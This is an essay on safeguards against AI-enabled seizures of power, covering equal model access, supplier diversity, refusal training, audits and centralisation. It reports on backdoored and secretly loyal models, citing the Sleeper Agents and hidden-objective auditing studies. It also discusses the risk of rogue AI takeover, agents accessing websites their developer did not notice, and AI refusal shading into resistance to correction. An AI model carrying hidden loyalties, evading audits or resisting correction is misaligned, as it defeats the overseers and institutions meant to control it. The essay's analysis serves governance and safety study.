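Even very fast progress doesn't necessarily put one group in charge if others have equally good AI. Cotra proposes requiring AI companies to offer for sale any model they use internally. Police forces, courts and rival companies could then defend themselves with the same AI that a company's leaders might use against them.

No law requires this, and Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. The pause is a sensible precaution against criminals, but it widens the gap between what the company's staff can use and what everyone else can. Under Cotra's rule, Anthropic could withhold a dangerous model from the public only if its own staff didn't use it either, which would also slow automated research.

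The rule's main weakness is that being able to buy a model doesn't give people equal power. A company could run a million copies for itself and sell access to a few at a high price. Any buyer with bad intentions would also get the most capable AI in the world.

Forethought instead recommends sharing the best systems with several independent institutions. A legislature could use them to examine the executive's actions, and a court could use them to test the government's evidence. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest that governments buy AI tools to strengthen the checks between their branches, and give civil society timely access to AI that can detect and challenge unlawful uses. These are still only recommendations. They would give criminals fewer dangerous abilities than open sale would, but a court would gain little from access if it lacked the staff and computing power to use the systems.

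Forethought also wants armies to buy AI from several suppliers. Whether that helps depends on how much force a coup needs. In an invented example, four companies each supply a quarter of an army's robots, and each company's robots have an independent 10% chance of being secretly loyal to a plotter. If the coup needs three-quarters of the robots, the plotter's chance of having enough falls from 10% with one supplier to about 0.4% with four. But if a quarter of the robots could seize the capital while the rest waited for orders, the chance rises to about 34%, because one disloyal supplier is enough. This is a good reason for Forethought's second rule, that no one person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

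### Making AI refuse

A takeover would also fail if the AI refused to take part, no matter how fast AI advanced or how far ahead the leader was. Cotra's other proposal would require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it hard for a chief executive to secretly train the models otherwise. Forethought adds that AI systems doing research should refuse to insert secret loyalties into their successors, and that a company's security should protect against even its own senior executives.

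AI companies have begun to publish how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, from January 2026, asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed, and to refuse to help even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether a bid for power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the person is using a fair process such as an election, whether courts and the press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Helping a group seize extreme and illegitimate control is one of the few things Claude must never do, however good the argument seems.

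OpenAI's Model Spec focuses more on whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's own rules come first, then instructions from businesses that build products with its models, then instructions from users. The company also says nobody should use its models for persecution or mass surveillance.

Publishing a document that describes how a model should behave lets outsiders compare the model's behaviour with what its developer promised. But training doesn't reliably produce the behaviour the developer intends, and a company can rewrite the document. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models but not some that it trains for specialised uses, so a plotter might have access to a model with different rules.

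An AI system that refuses orders it considers illegitimate could be mistaken, or could refuse to let people correct it. Anthropic tries to limit this danger by asking Claude to refuse to take part, but not to sabotage anything or try to escape. Similarly, a soldier who won't fire on a crowd is less dangerous than one who launches a counter-coup. However, refusal stops a plot only if the plotters can't retrain the model or switch to another one.

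### What an outside auditor can check today

On September 29, 2026, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary commitment. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that it sets out "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside assessments and supervision by independent boards. President Trump described it as "morally binding". David Sacks, his AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

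The accord gives the government no way to enforce it. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can punish a company. An independent committee is supposed to read them, but Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained that this committee is each company's board of directors. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he could replace the directors who would be checking his conduct. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, though Desai's own firm sells such assessments.

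Outsiders can discover a good deal about an AI company. The independent lab Transluce found that OpenAI's agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, something OpenAI itself had not noticed. When a company cooperates, auditors can also interview staff and study internal records, as METR did at Anthropic. Anthropic has since begun working with evaluators inside the company. But a company can redact what its auditors publish, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment.

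Secret loyalties are much harder to find. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, then challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, as a customer would, and failed. This is good evidence that auditors need access to more than a model's messages, but much weaker evidence that they would catch a loyalty planted by a company's entire AI workforce.

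A model might also behave well until it meets a particular trigger. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour. Auditors can't try every possible trigger, so today's audits can find a secret loyalty but can't prove that a model has none. Auditors also have to know that the model they test is the one the company or army is using.

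### Supervision or competition

Most of these safeguards need someone with the power to enforce them, who could abuse that power. A government could merge all advanced AI development into one supervised project, which would end the race between its companies and leave more time for safety work. But this would also put the best AI under a single chain of command, and no domestic rival could match it. Forethought advises governments to create such a project only if they need it to reduce other risks, and to protect it against a coup from the start.

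Cotra points out that keeping several companies level with each other would tighten the race between them, leaving each less time to make its AI safe, and that governments would find it hard to do anyway.

Using the invented model from the last section, suppose that when several companies race, superintelligence has a 50% chance of obeying its owners, who then have a 10% chance of using it to take control. If disobedient AI takes over 60% of the time, the total risk of takeover is 35%, with 5 points from owners and 30 from AI acting on its own. Now suppose a single project raises the chance of obedience to 70%. The risk from disobedient AI falls to 18%, but the total risk falls only if the chance that the project's leaders misuse obedient AI is below about 24%. Centralising therefore makes more sense for someone who fears a rogue AI and trusts the government than for someone who fears the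 government more than a rogue AI.

A government that left the companies separate but could halt their training would pose a milder version of the same problem. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed power to halt training could let a government slow every company except one it favoured. The Trump administration's attempt to punish Anthropic for refusing its contract terms makes this worry realistic. Officials would have less room for favouritism if the law set one published threshold for every company than if they approved each training run separately.

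Altman described the dilemma in an August interview, reported in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026). He feared that a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI, and he thought that fear of AI escaping human control could help cause this. He said people who want to protect the world start to think, "We should trade off a lot of liberty for safety." Wheatley took this as a reference to Amodei.

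Three months later, Altman himself proposed limits on superintelligence. The two positions are compatible if every leading company accepts the same limits and none sets them alone. OpenAI still maintains that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, and elsewhere it says it wants power to be broadly distributed, but its own strongest models remain closed.

Sacks dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that an industry was shaping the rules to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable, since a rich company can afford audits more easily than a challenger can, and capability thresholds might keep today's leaders, including Anthropic, ahead. But the plan would exempt companies far from the frontier, and a waiting period would hold back whoever was in the lead. The charge also applies to the accord Sacks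 praised, which leaves companies to police themselves.

A leader determined to seize power might remove the safeguards first. Forethought acknowledges this risk but argues that some safeguards, such as oversight by a separate branch of government, are hard for one person to remove. Others could keep a leader from ever seeing a clear opportunity to seize power. Forethought also thinks powerful people have a selfish reason to agree to strong protections now, because none of them can be sure who will end up with the best AI. That reason will weaken if one of them gets far ahead in AI.
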